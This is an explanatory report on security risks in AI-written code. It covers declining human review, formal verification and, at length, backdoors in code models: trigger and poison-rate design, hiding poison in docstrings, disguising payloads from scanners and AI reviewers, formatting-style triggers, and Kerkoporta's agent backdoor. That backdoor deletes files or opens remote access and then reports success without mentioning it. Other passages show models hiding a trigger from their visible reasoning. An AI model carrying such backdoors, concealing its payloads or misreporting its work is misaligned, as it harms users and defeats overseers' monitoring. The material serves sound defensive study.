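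Two summaries of a 2025 study by Yan and colleagues disagree about the vulnerability rates it found. Tessa and colleagues cite it for rates of 33–45%, rising to 70% in some languages. Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, gives 9.8–42.1% and describes the study as focused on Python. Livshits's account is more detailed, and a study of mainly one language seems an unlikely source for a comparison between languages.

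Human programmers make these mistakes too. Livshits describes a study by Chong and colleagues that compared C programs written by people with those written by GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model. A static analyser found 11.2% more security issues in the model's solutions to one set of programming puzzles than in the human solutions, and 7.1% more in its implementations of standard algorithms. The model often left out defensive checks, such as making sure that data fits in the memory set aside for it.

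An attacker can hide among such mistakes. Suppose that an attacker interferes with a share *a* of the programs that models write, that a share *s* of those contain a flaw, and that a share *b* of all the other programs contain one by accident. If a reviewer finds a flaw, the probability that an attacker had interfered with the program is

a·s / (a·s + (1 − a)·b)

An attacker might interfere with one program in 1,000 and succeed in planting a flaw 90% of the time. If 5% of programs would have the flaw anyway, the probability that a flawed program was sabotaged is about 1.8%. If 40% would have it anyway, the probability is about 0.2%. These inputs are only illustrative, but a reviewer who finds a missing check has little reason to suspect sabotage, and will probably fix the code without looking for a planted comment or a poisoned model. A propagandist's false claims are similarly hard to recognize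 as deliberate, because chatbots also get facts wrong without interference.

### What developers accept from an assistant

Flawed suggestions matter only if developers keep them. Developers were already copying insecure code before they had AI assistants. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding that 15.4% of Android apps contained code copied from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, and that 97.9% of these had vulnerabilities.

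Perry and colleagues tested whether people write less secure code when they use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model. They randomly assigned participants to work with or without the assistant, and analysed the results for 33 people with it and 14 without. Everyone could search the web. The participants worked on five tasks in Python, JavaScript and C, including encrypting text, restricting access to files and adding a record to a database. Two researchers judged the security of each solution.

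The group with the assistant wrote insecure solutions more often on four of the five tasks, and was more likely to believe its code was secure. That overconfidence would help an attacker, since people who think their code is safe have less reason to check it. The effect might be stronger in ordinary work, because the researchers had told participants that the problems were related to security. But the groups were small, two-thirds of the participants were undergraduates, and only 15% were professionals.

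In *Lost at C* (2022), Sandoval and colleagues found a much smaller effect. They asked 58 students to program a shopping list in C, some with a Codex-based assistant and some without. Those with the assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than the others. Perry and colleagues call this result inconclusive and note that it came from a less powerful model and a single language. Their own results were mixed on the one task that used C. Munir and colleagues cite both studies as showing that developers with assistants tend to write less secure code, which overstates what *Lost at C* found.

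Nobody had tampered with the assistant in either experiment. Oh and colleagues tested a poisoned one in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2024), in which thirty professional developers completed three programming tasks. Those who used a poisoned chat assistant were more likely to include insecure code than those who used a poisoned completion tool or no tool at all. The size of the difference is uncertain with so few people, but the result suggests that professional experience is not enough protection. A chat assistant may be more dangerous than a completion tool because it supplies a whole function, which takes more effort to read than the end of a line.

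### Review of AI-written changes

In these experiments, people wrote code with help from a tool. Many developers now receive finished changes from an agent, and the main human safeguard is review. A developer or agent submits a pull request, a proposed change to a codebase, and a colleague normally reads it before it is merged into the main version.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

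The total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

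When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those labelled as AI-authored were about as likely as others to receive a human review, and took about 20% longer to get from that review to merging. Reviewers were therefore not treating AI-authored changes more lightly. The company had more changes than its reviewers could handle, and sent some of them to automated tools instead. A pull request there containing an attacker's flaw would have been less likely to get a human review in 2026 than in 2024.

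This was one company, and it was unusually committed to AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. By the end of the study period, 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI use. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such traces. The rate for pull requests with traces was typically lower, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors were responsible for it.

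The review rate fell below 30% among contributors the study classes as fleet operators. Their rate had been only about 50% in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI pull requests, so AI can't explain all of the difference. Still, human review generally declined as the signs of automation increased.

### Ways of checking code

Some kinds of manipulation are much easier to catch in code than in prose, because a developer who doubts a program can run it, while a reader who doubts a chatbot's answer has to look for a better source.

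| Check | What it can do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling the program | Reject malformed code and, in some languages, certain memory errors | Valid code that does the wrong thing |
| Functional tests | Reveal wrong results on inputs the developer chose | Flaws that appear only on other inputs |
| Static analysis | Flag code that breaks a known rule | Flaws outside its rules, and many within them |
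| Fuzzing, or running the program on masses of generated inputs | Reveal crashes that no one anticipated | Flaws that cause no crash or need a very rare input |
| Running the program in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment | Limit the damage of harmful actions during the trial | Flaws that an attacker exploits after release |

A study by He and colleagues found no sign that developers were undoing more AI-written code, as they should be if it were causing obvious trouble. As output doubled, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the week or two after an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

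That is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but weak evidence about planted vulnerabilities, because a team reverses a change after noticing a problem, and an attacker wants a flaw that nobody notices. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems. The growing number of pull requests can also lower the share that are reversals.

Language models that review code can find flaws that other tools miss. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) concerns bugs in which software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work, often without causing a failure that automated tools can recognise. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), Anthropic tested models on 21 known logic bugs in four open-source projects. Given only the source code, Claude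 Mythos 5 found 11 and the newer Mythos 5.2 found 15. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, and fuzzing with help from Mythos 5 found none.

Newer models may have had an advantage because they could recall many of the older bugs without seeing the code. Mythos 5.2 found five of the nine bugs that no model recalled. Telling the model what to look for helped greatly. When the researchers stated the rule that the software should obey, Mythos 5 found 20 of the 21. A reviewer looking for a planted flaw usually doesn't have that hint.

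Livshits objects to relying on AI reviewers at all, because failing to find a flaw is only weak evidence that none exists. Large programs have too many possible paths to explore them all, and the most valuable flaws often lie on rare ones, such as error-handling code. An attacker with a stronger model or more time may find what the defender missed, and next year's models may find flaws in code that passes review today.

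A mathematical proof can cover every path through a program, within stated limits. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a software verification firm, that produced proofs for 123 open-source libraries. The researchers started from existing fuzz tests, which feed generated inputs to a library and check for failures. They turned each test into a precise statement that the program would exit normally for every input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. Claude then wrote a proof, and the proof checker Rocq verified it.

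A typical proof ran to about 600,000 lines, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. Nobody had to read it or trust Claude's reasoning, because Rocq checked it. When a bug made the statement being proved false, Claude fixed the program and proved the new version. One bug, in an image decoder, required about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory to appear, so ordinary fuzzing was unlikely to find it. If an attacker had planted a memory error of this kind in code covered by a proof, the proof would have failed.

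However, the guarantees are narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they cover specific entry points into the libraries, for single-threaded programs in a simplified model of Linux on RISC-V, a type of processor. Most laptops and servers use other processors, so they run a different compiled version of the same source code. The proofs do not show that the libraries are free of other bugs.

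To extend proofs to other kinds of flaw, someone must state exactly what the software should do. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, notes that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use an application. Livshits expects the human part of the process to be the weak point. In Astrogator, one system he describes, the user confirms a formal description of the task. It verified 83% of correct programs and caught 92% of incorrect ones. A person must judge the rest, and developers who work quickly with AI tend to accept whatever the AI proposes.

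The project with Theorem avoided this difficulty by taking its statements from existing tests. That made the work easier to automate but limited the proofs to the failures those tests check for. A query can let a visitor read other customers' orders without crashing or misusing memory, so such a proof could hold for both the insecure and secure versions of the shop's website.

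## Poisoned training data and backdoored code models

An attacker can influence a coding model's suggestions before a programmer asks it for help. Coding models learn from files that strangers have published, so the attacker can publish files that teach an insecure habit, such as pasting customers' names into a database query. The attacker can also train an open-weight model on such files and offer the result for download.

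### Trigger, payload and poison rate

Attackers usually try to install a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a particular feature, the trigger, because a model that wrote insecure code for everyone would soon attract attention. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) defines a backdoor by its trigger, payload and poison rate.

A clean training example is a pair (x, y), where x is an input and y is the output a developer would want. The trigger is a function t that changes the input, for example by adding an odd word to a file. The payload is a function p that changes the output, for example by replacing a safe query with an unsafe one. The attacker makes poisoned versions (t(x), p(y)) of some clean examples and adds them to the training set. The poison rate is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. Training on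 both kinds teaches the model to do its ordinary work but produce the altered output when the trigger appears.

If f is the trained model, the attacker has to balance two probabilities:

attack success rate = Pr[ f(t(x)) = p(y) ]

false-trigger rate = Pr[ f(x) = p(y) ]

The attack success rate is the chance that the model produces the payload when the trigger is present, and the false-trigger rate is the chance that it does so when the trigger is absent. Even a low false-trigger rate can expose an attack, because most requests contain no trigger. If the rates are 90% and 2%, and one request in 1,000 contains the trigger, then in 100,000 requests the model will produce the payload 90 times with the trigger and 1,998 times without it. That is about 22 accidental payloads for each intended one, and any of them might lead someone to investigate.

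If someone triggers a backdoor by accident, how much this reveals depends on the payload. A command that deletes the user's files is more suspicious than a missing check in a web form, which looks like a mistake an untampered model would make.

### Hiding the poison from data cleaning

The early work on code targeted autocompleters, which suggest the next few characters as a programmer types. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) attacked one based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and Pythia, which Microsoft had built into its Visual Studio editor. One of their payloads was ECB, an outdated way of encrypting data. ECB encrypts each block of a message separately, so identical blocks stay identical after encryption and an eavesdropper can see the repetition.

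Schuster and colleagues took files from popular projects and inserted lines that select an encryption mode, always the insecure ECB. The files did not have to work, because training does not run them. In this version, the trigger was any code where a programmer chooses an encryption mode. In a targeted version, the poisoned files also contained text typical of one victim, such as a copyright notice or the name of an in-house module. Other files without that text showed the secure choice, so the model learned to recommend ECB only to the victim.

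When the researchers trained the GPT-2 autocompleter directly on their files, the general version of the attack raised the probability that ECB was the top suggestion from 0% to 100%. The targeted version raised it from 0% to 73% in the victim's project, and the model almost never put ECB first elsewhere.

An attacker without access to the model would have to get the files into its training set. At the time, developers typically chose training code from projects with many stars, which are GitHub's equivalent of likes. Schuster and colleagues found that 600 stars could put a repository among the top 5,000 Python projects, and that several online services sold stars.

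The poisoned files were easy to detect because they contained the insecure code explicitly. A developer could run a static analyser over the training set and remove whatever it flagged. When Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) repeated this kind of attack with a different payload in *TROJANPUZZLE*, a single rule in the analyser Semgrep caught every poisoned file.

They then moved the poison into docstrings, passages of documentation inside a Python program, and called this version Covert. Python does not run a docstring, so analysers generally ignore it, but a language model learns from it like any other text. A developer who knew what to look for could still defeat Covert by searching the whole file for the insecure line.

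TrojanPuzzle also removes part of that line. If the insecure line contains a telltale word that normally also appears elsewhere in programs of that kind, the attacker makes several copies of each poisoned file and, in each copy, replaces the word in both places with the same random word. The model learns to copy the word from the other place into the insecure line, although the poisoned files never contain the complete line. When a real program supplies the telltale word, the model completes the line with it.

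In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter version of CodeGen, an open-weight model, on 80,000 Python files, of which 160 (0.2%) were poisoned. They tried to induce four types of weakness and tested for each by having the model complete 40 unseen programs. One was SQL injection, for which the payload was a query with quotation marks around its placeholders, which undoes their protection.

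| Attack | Location of the poison | Success within 10 suggestions | Success within 50 suggestions | Within 10, with twice as many training files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues' method | In the code | 41.88% | 56.88% | 36.25% |
| Covert | In docstrings | 41.25% | 54.58% | 34.79% |
| TrojanPuzzle | In docstrings, with part of the payload missing | 20.42% | 38.54% | 20.0% |

These rates count a program as a success if any of the suggestions contained the payload, so they overstate the risk to a programmer who sees only one suggestion. Even before the attack, the model wrote a flaw of the intended type within ten suggestions for an average of 3.75% of the programs. Still, hiding the poison in docstrings barely lowered the success rate, while leaving out part of the payload roughly halved it.

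Doubling the number of training files halved the share that was poisoned but barely changed the results. Aghakhani and colleagues did not find this surprising, because language models are known to memorise rare items in their training data. But more passes over the same data could weaken the attack. For one security weakness, the success rate of the unhidden version of the attack fell from 72.5% after two passes to 45% after ten.

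Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, pointed out that defenders had two easy options against TrojanPuzzle. They could delete all comments and docstrings before training, or scan the model's output, because the finished suggestion was still ordinary insecure code. CodeBreaker, the attack the paper proposes, puts the poison back in the code and disguises the flaw.

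The researchers had GPT-4 repeatedly rewrite the vulnerable code so that it did the same thing but was harder to recognise. After each round, they ran the versions through three analysers and kept those that got past the most analysers with the least change. They then checked the remaining versions with two more analysers. They disguised some versions further, until GPT-4 also missed the flaw when reviewing the code. Because the poisoned model learned to write the disguised version, a scan of its suggestions would miss the flaw too.

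CodeBreaker again used the small CodeGen model and 160 files in 80,000. In one case study, the payload left a web page open to cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in another visitor's browser. The researchers collected 400 suggestions with the trigger and 400 without it. These are the numbers that contained the payload, for the version designed to evade static analysers:

| Trigger | With trigger, after one pass | Without trigger, after one pass | With trigger, after three passes | Without trigger, after three passes |
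|---|---|---|---|---|
| A comment in English | 178 | 2 | 123 | 0 |
| An arbitrary line of code | 173 | 73 | 153 | 15 |
| A line that many web programs contain | 157 | 32 | 113 | 10 |

The English comment separated the two cases best. Yan and colleagues think the model has more trouble treating a line of code as a signal because it looks like the ordinary code the model already knows. But developers write the common line all the time and are unlikely to type the attacker's comment by chance. An attacker who wants a trigger that victims will type on their own may therefore have to accept more false activations.

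For comparison, the unhidden attack produced 154 insecure suggestions with the English comment after one pass, and the scanners caught all of them. CodeBreaker shows that in 2024 a training set could pass a scan and still be poisoned. It did not test the reviewing models of 2026 or coding models close to the size of today's leading ones.

### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether attackers need to poison a fixed share of a model's training data. Researchers used to express the amount of poison this way, which made large models look safe. If an attacker needed to poison 0.1% of the data, a thousand times as much training text would require a thousand times as much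 poison. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters.

In the main comparison, each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. If n is the number of poisoned documents, L their average length in tokens, and N the number of parameters, the poisoned share of the training data is

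n × L / (20 × N)

The 250 poisoned documents, averaging 1,680 tokens each, made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor still worked in models of every size and took hold at a similar stage of training. With 100 documents, it did not work in any of them.

The backdoor in this experiment was meant to make the model continue with random text when a particular phrase appeared in the input, which could make the model useless on any page containing the phrase. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged, and the increases exceeded 200 by the end of training.

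They chose gibberish partly because they could measure it as soon as the initial training ended. According to Anthropic, researchers must train a model further to write code before they can reliably measure a backdoor that makes it produce vulnerable code. Anthropic also notes that earlier work found such backdoors harder to install than gibberish ones, and that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for them or for larger models.

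Smaller experiments with other payloads gave some support for the pattern. Souly and colleagues continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, teaching it to switch from English to German at a trigger. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B, a chat model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. In both cases, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. For the harmful requests, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect.

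Together with the TrojanPuzzle result, this makes it plausible that the number of files needed for a code backdoor also stays roughly constant as the training set grows. That number could be much higher than 250, because producing random text is a single, crude behaviour, whereas a useful code backdoor has to produce working programs with a particular flaw only in the right places.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

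The models in the gibberish experiment had only finished their initial training. Before releasing a model, a developer normally trains it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. This further training might remove a backdoor.

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, is the best-known evidence against that hope. The researchers trained models to respond to a simple trigger, such as a particular year in the prompt. As Syros and colleagues summarise the coding experiment, the model wrote secure code without the trigger and vulnerable code with it, even after alignment training. The methods that failed to remove such backdoors included training on examples of good behaviour and adversarial training, which looks for inputs that make a model misbehave and trains it not to. But the researchers installed the backdoors themselves, so the work doesn't show that an outsider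 could have done so.

Later findings are mixed. Souly and colleagues found that more training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, and that the speed depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They did not test whether any of their backdoors would survive realistic safety training. They cite a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues in which gibberish backdoors survived two common kinds of further training, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. They also report that backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* were more likely to persist in larger models, though those backdoors did not come from the initial training data.

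Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *Poison with Style*, tried to clean a poisoned coding model by training it on 8,000 secure programs from *Sleeper Agents*. For one type of weakness, the share of vulnerable completions on triggered prompts went from 97.6% to 97.8%. For SQL injection, it fell from 72.4% to 60.2%. None of the secure programs contained the trigger, which probably explains much of the backdoor's persistence, since training only on ordinary requests does little to change how a model responds to the trigger.

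### A trigger that the victim supplies

An attacker who publishes a tampered model has a much easier job than one who poisons another developer's data. The first attacker controls all of training, including the poison rate and the order of training, and has no data cleaning to get past. The difficulty is getting the trigger into the victim's requests, which the attacker cannot access after publishing the model.

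*Poison with Style* solves this by using a habit many programmers already have. Python projects often adopt a formatting style, which sets rules such as where to break a long line and does not affect what the code does. A program called a formatter applies the style automatically. Tran and colleagues examined the contribution rules of popular Python projects on GitHub and found that 68% enforced a style. An attacker could also learn a particular developer's style from their published code.

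The researchers used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model from Alibaba. They first trained it on more than 100,000 real programs in five popular styles so that it learned to tell the styles apart. Then they trained it on equal numbers of poisoned examples, which paired code in the trigger style with a vulnerable completion, and benign examples, which paired other code with a secure one. For most experiments, the trigger was the style of a formatter called Yapf, the most distinctive of the five.

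They poisoned a separate copy of the model for each of five weaknesses, and tested each copy on programs written by a model, on real programs that did related work, and on a random selection of real programs. These are the results for three of the weaknesses, with the rate on triggered prompts before the slash and the rate on other prompts after it:

| Weakness | Model-written programs | Related real programs | Random real programs |
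|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to check input | 94.9% / 3.2% | 90.9% / 5.8% | 46.8% / 1.4% |
| Cross-site scripting | 94.1% / 17.7% | 95.2% / 9.5% | 83.2% / 0.6% |
| SQL injection | 67.2% / 25.3% | 35.3% / 1.1% | 1.0% / 0.0% |

The headline figure of 95% therefore comes from favourable conditions. On random programs, the rate ranged from 83.2% to almost zero. Some of that drop is expected, because a function that never uses a database has no place for SQL injection. The untampered model produced these three weaknesses in at most 0.3% of the random programs, so 46.8% is still a very large increase.

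Formatting also worked better than a fixed phrase of the kind used in *Sleeper Agents*. For failures to check input in random programs, the fixed phrase reached 7.2% and the formatting reached 46.8%. Tran and colleagues attribute this to the formatting appearing throughout the file, which gives the model many chances to detect it. Adding instructions to avoid the weakness barely affected the attack, presumably because the formatting was still there.

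However, developers could take the simple precaution of running CodeQL, a widely used scanner, on the finished file. Tran and colleagues used CodeQL both to select the vulnerable training examples and to judge the results, so the same queries would have flagged every completion they counted as a success. Another scanner might have missed some of them, and an attacker could use CodeBreaker's methods to disguise the vulnerable code.

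The poisoned models were also somewhat worse at programming. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the original model solved 85.4% and the poisoned versions solved between 73.8% and 82.9%. Someone who carefully compared them with the original might have wondered why a supposedly improved model performed worse.

### A backdoor that acts through an agent

With a coding agent, the payload can be a tool call. This is a structured request that names a tool, such as the command line, and specifies its input. The harness runs the request if it is correctly formed. Kerkoporta trains a model to make a harmful but correctly formed tool call when a trigger appears in its context.

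The trigger was a made-up keyword that the agent came across in a file's name or contents while doing another task. For example, a user might ask the agent to find unfinished notes in a project, and the search results would include the keyword. An attacker could put such a keyword in a public project without accessing the victim's computer. Anyone reading the file would see nothing dangerous, because the instruction it triggers is stored in the model's weights.

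Syros and colleagues tested three payloads. One deleted the project's files, another changed the computer's settings so that the user's later commands would leak to the attacker, and the third let the attacker connect to the computer and take control. Deleting the files ended the user's task, but the other two payloads could run alongside it, so the agent could finish the task and report success without mentioning the payload.

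The researchers used two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, which are small enough to run on an ordinary computer. They based the training set on about 2,400 programming tasks that a larger model had solved correctly. They paired each poisoned record with a matching one that had no trigger or payload, in which the agent carried on with its task. This taught the model to react to the keyword instead of to file searches in general.

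On tasks similar to the training set, the attack succeeded in 85.9–100% of attempts. On five public projects that the models had not seen in training, the result depended heavily on the poison rate:

| Poison rate | Success on similar tasks | Success on unseen projects |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 85.9–100% | 32.7–63.4% |
| 50% | 85.9–100% | 84.1–94.8% |

Syros and colleagues calculate the poison rate relative to the clean examples. Since each poisoned record had a clean partner, a rate of 50% meant that a quarter of the whole training set was poisoned. Someone who controls the training process can poison that much data, but it is more than a thousand times the poisoned share of the training data for Souly and colleagues' smallest model. It is not known how many poisoned files in public data would be enough to plant a backdoor like this.

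In these tests, the false-trigger rate was zero in every condition but one, a project in which the 9B model set up the attacker's connection in 25% of runs without seeing the keyword.

The backdoor also worked outside Claude Code, the harness whose format the training records followed. With one of the payloads, the 4B model's success rate was 97.0% in Claude Code, 74.0% in an open-source harness called Pi, and 37.3% in Codex, where commands take a different form. The researchers also trained a version to respond to the keyword only if the harness offered a tool found in Claude Code. When that tool was missing, the keyword never led to a successful attack, although the 9B model still produced the payload in 1–2% of runs without the keyword. A tester who tried the right keyword in a different harness could therefore have missed the backdoor.

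### Why Kerkoporta needed a second stage of training

The first stage of training made the models worse at their ordinary work. In that stage, they learned to imitate finished records of a larger model solving tasks step by step. On a long task, though, a model has to continue from its own earlier steps, which may differ from anything in the records. The models also ran out of time more often, and Syros and colleagues think this is because they picked up the larger model's habit of reasoning at length.

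The 4B model's score fell from 42.9% to 38.1% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and from 31.0% to 24.1% on a test of command-line tasks. Drops of that size could put people off downloading the model, and a careful user might ask what caused them.

The second stage used reinforcement learning. The model attempted ordinary programming tasks, an automatic checker scored the results, and training made the more successful attempts more likely. Because the model was learning from its own attempts, it recovered some of the ability it had lost through imitation. After 12 rounds, the 4B model scored 40.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 35.6% on the command-line test, which was higher than the original model's score. The attack success rate rose from 94.8% to 96.2%.

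Recovery was less complete for the 9B model. Its score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 54.3% to 47.4% in the first stage and was 47.3% after the second. Syros and colleagues say that reinforcement learning recovered most or all of the loss, but for this model that is true only if one excludes the tasks on which it ran out of time, which a user who gave up waiting would count as failures.

Still, the second stage is another case in which further training on ordinary work left a backdoor in place. It also needed few resources by the standards of AI research, using 100–200 tasks and four specialised processors for each model.

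### Visible reasoning as a warning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they act. Kerkoporta's poisoned records included such reasoning, which stated that the model had noticed the trigger keyword and would produce the payload. When the researchers left this reasoning out, success on unseen projects fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the 4B model and from 84.1% to zero for the 9B model. The reasoning seems to have helped the models connect the keyword with the payload in unfamiliar projects.

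It also reveals the attack. A person or program that checked the agent's reasoning would see the trigger mentioned just before a harmful command. But the user would have to read the reasoning in time or have a monitor that could stop the command, and many people use agents so that they don't have to watch every step.

Attackers may be able to overcome this weakness. Severi and colleagues gradually trained a poisoned model to produce the attacker's output while its reasoning looked harmless. Citing this work, Syros and colleagues suggest that a similar method could work for Kerkoporta, but they did not try it.

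*AKRASIA* shows that models can also hide the cause of their behaviour when a prompt tells them to. Chua, Nambiar and colleagues (2026) call the attack a backdoor, but it involves no training. The attacker rewrites the victim's prompt, adding a trigger, examples of how to respond to it, and an instruction not to mention it. To do this, the attacker must control a service that the victim uses to improve prompts, or be able to intercept the victim's messages.

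In the code-writing test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 added the attacker's payload to an otherwise normal solution in 55.2% of cases, Claude Sonnet 5 in 61.7% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 90.4%. With the same prompt but no trigger, GPT-5.5 still produced the payload in 34.5% of cases, so the trigger controlled that model's behaviour rather poorly. The paper's headline figure of 99.34% comes from multiple-choice questions about code, where success meant that the model chose a wrong answer.

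Two experienced developers also looked at samples of prompts, reasoning and answers. They found the trigger in 80% of cases when the prompt did not ask the model to hide it, and in only 30–40% when it did. These figures are rough because they come from only two people and 35 samples. But together with the success rates, they suggest that a reader cannot rely on a model's stated reasoning to reveal what influenced it.

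The attack may not be realistic, since someone who can rewrite a victim's entire prompt could ask for the payload each time, without needing a trigger. A defender who saw the full prompt would also see the instruction to conceal the payload. AKRASIA adds to the evidence on poisoned models by showing that harmless-looking reasoning is weak evidence that a model is harmless, even if it is a commercial model that nobody has tampered with.

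### Who could poison a major developer's data

Anyone can put text on the web, and the leading developers collect a great deal of it. By the earlier estimate, an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia. That portion, far more than 250 documents, would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training set for language models, according to Souly and colleagues.

Publishing a page does not ensure that it gets into a model, however. DFRLab found nearly 10,000 pages of Russian propaganda in a public web archive but could detect no trace of them in Llama 3.1. Anthropic argues that attackers were already limited mainly by whether their material would enter the training set, not by how many examples they could write. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of a single page could always make that page longer.

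Imperfect filters are less reassuring when the number of poisoned pages an attacker needs is nearly constant. If a developer's filters removed 99% of the poisoned pages, an attacker would have to publish 25,000 to get 250 through. The Pravda network published 3.6 million articles in a year, so volume alone would not stop a determined state. Large numbers of similar pages are easier to notice, though, and Anthropic observes that defenders have the advantage of moving second. The developer can inspect the data and test the model after the attacker has committed to the poison.

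The poison would then have to survive the developer's later training, and the trigger would have to appear in the intended target's work. Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a complete attack. Poisoning a leading commercial model to write a chosen vulnerability is therefore still a plausible threat, but these experiments have demonstrated only parts of it.

A smaller company that trains an existing model on code from GitHub is more exposed to poisoning. TrojanPuzzle and CodeBreaker tested this kind of training, and 160 poisoned files were enough to compromise the model. Such a company may have fewer people to inspect its data, and its model gets less outside testing than one with millions of users.

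### Who downloads an unknown model

An attacker who publishes a tampered model avoids most of these obstacles but has to persuade someone to use it. Syros and colleagues argue that this has become easier because open-weight models are now good enough for programming and users can swap one for another in the same harness. Public sites such as Hugging Face offer many modified versions of well-known models, so one advertised as faster or better at a certain task would not look unusual. Kerkoporta's 4B model did beat the original on one test.

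Users have little evidence to help them decide whether to trust a model. A programmer can check a suspicious package by reading its source code, but nobody can find a backdoor by reading a model's several billion weights, and there is no established way to certify that a model is free of one. Ordinary tests of ability don't help much, since a well-made backdoor doesn't change the scores. Researchers have developed methods of scanning models for poisoning, with limited success so far.

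Neither Syros and colleagues nor Tran and colleagues measured how many people run coding agents on models from unknown publishers. Surely far fewer people do this than use the leading commercial models, so a published model will usually reach fewer victims than a successful attack on a major developer's data. But publishing a model depends far less on luck. An attacker targeting one company might need only one employee to try the model in a harness that can reach the company's code.

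The 96.2% success rate applies only after that employee has installed the model and the agent has read the keyword. The attacker can expose the agent to the keyword by putting it in a project the company is likely to use. After that, the harness's permissions matter more than the model's score on any benchmark. An agent in a sandbox with no network access could still delete its working copy of the project, but it could not send the user's commands to the attacker or let the attacker connect.

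## Comments and prompts that make a model write vulnerable code

An attacker who cannot poison a model's training data, or persuade anyone to download an altered copy, may still be able to make an ordinary model write insecure code by putting a request for it in the model's input. The request may be a comment in a source file, a line in a prompt or a setting in somebody's account. Researchers have found this easy to demonstrate, but it is harder to tell how much of the vulnerable code is due to the request, and how an attacker would get the request into a stranger's prompt.

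### Seven hundred unfinished web programs

Munir and colleagues, whose results on ordinary coding tasks served earlier as a baseline, also measured what the same ten open-weight models write when a comment asks for something insecure. They prepared 700 unfinished Python programs that each handle a visitor's request to a website. In each, text from the visitor reaches a sensitive operation, such as a database query, a file path or an operating-system command. A comment beginning with a word such as "TODO" told the model what the missing part should do. The programs covered ten types of weakness, including SQL injection and cross-site scripting.

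Each model completed every program once. For the baseline, the models used the same prompt to complete 700 ordinary Python tasks with harmless comments. The researchers ran five detectors on the results: a static analyser, a tool that traces a visitor's input through the program, a check for known patterns, a search for exposed passwords and keys, and a small language model. As before, they counted any weakness of at least medium severity, whichever detector reported it.

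With the insecure comments, 77.4–92.3% of the completions were vulnerable, depending on the model, compared with the baseline of 1.7–5.1%. Among the vulnerable completions with insecure comments, 86–91% had a weakness that the detectors rated as high or critical severity.

Munir and colleagues express the difference with two measures. If A is a model's vulnerability rate with the insecure comments and B is its rate on ordinary tasks, then

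malicious susceptibility shift = A − B

relative susceptibility ratio = A / B

Granite-4.0-H-Micro, a 3-billion-parameter model from IBM, wrote vulnerable programs in 12 of 700 ordinary tasks (1.7%) and in 589 of 700 tasks with insecure comments (84.1%). The insecure comments therefore raised the rate by 82.4 percentage points, to about 49.1 times the ordinary rate.

| Model | Ordinary tasks | Insecure comments | Shift (points) | Ratio |
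|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0-H-Micro | 1.7% | 84.1% | 82.4 | 49.1 |
| Granite-4.0-H-Micro-Base | 4.4% | 92.3% | 87.9 | 20.8 |
| StarCoder2-Instruct | 5.1% | 88.6% | 83.5 | 17.2 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 2.9% | 77.6% | 74.7 | 27.1 |

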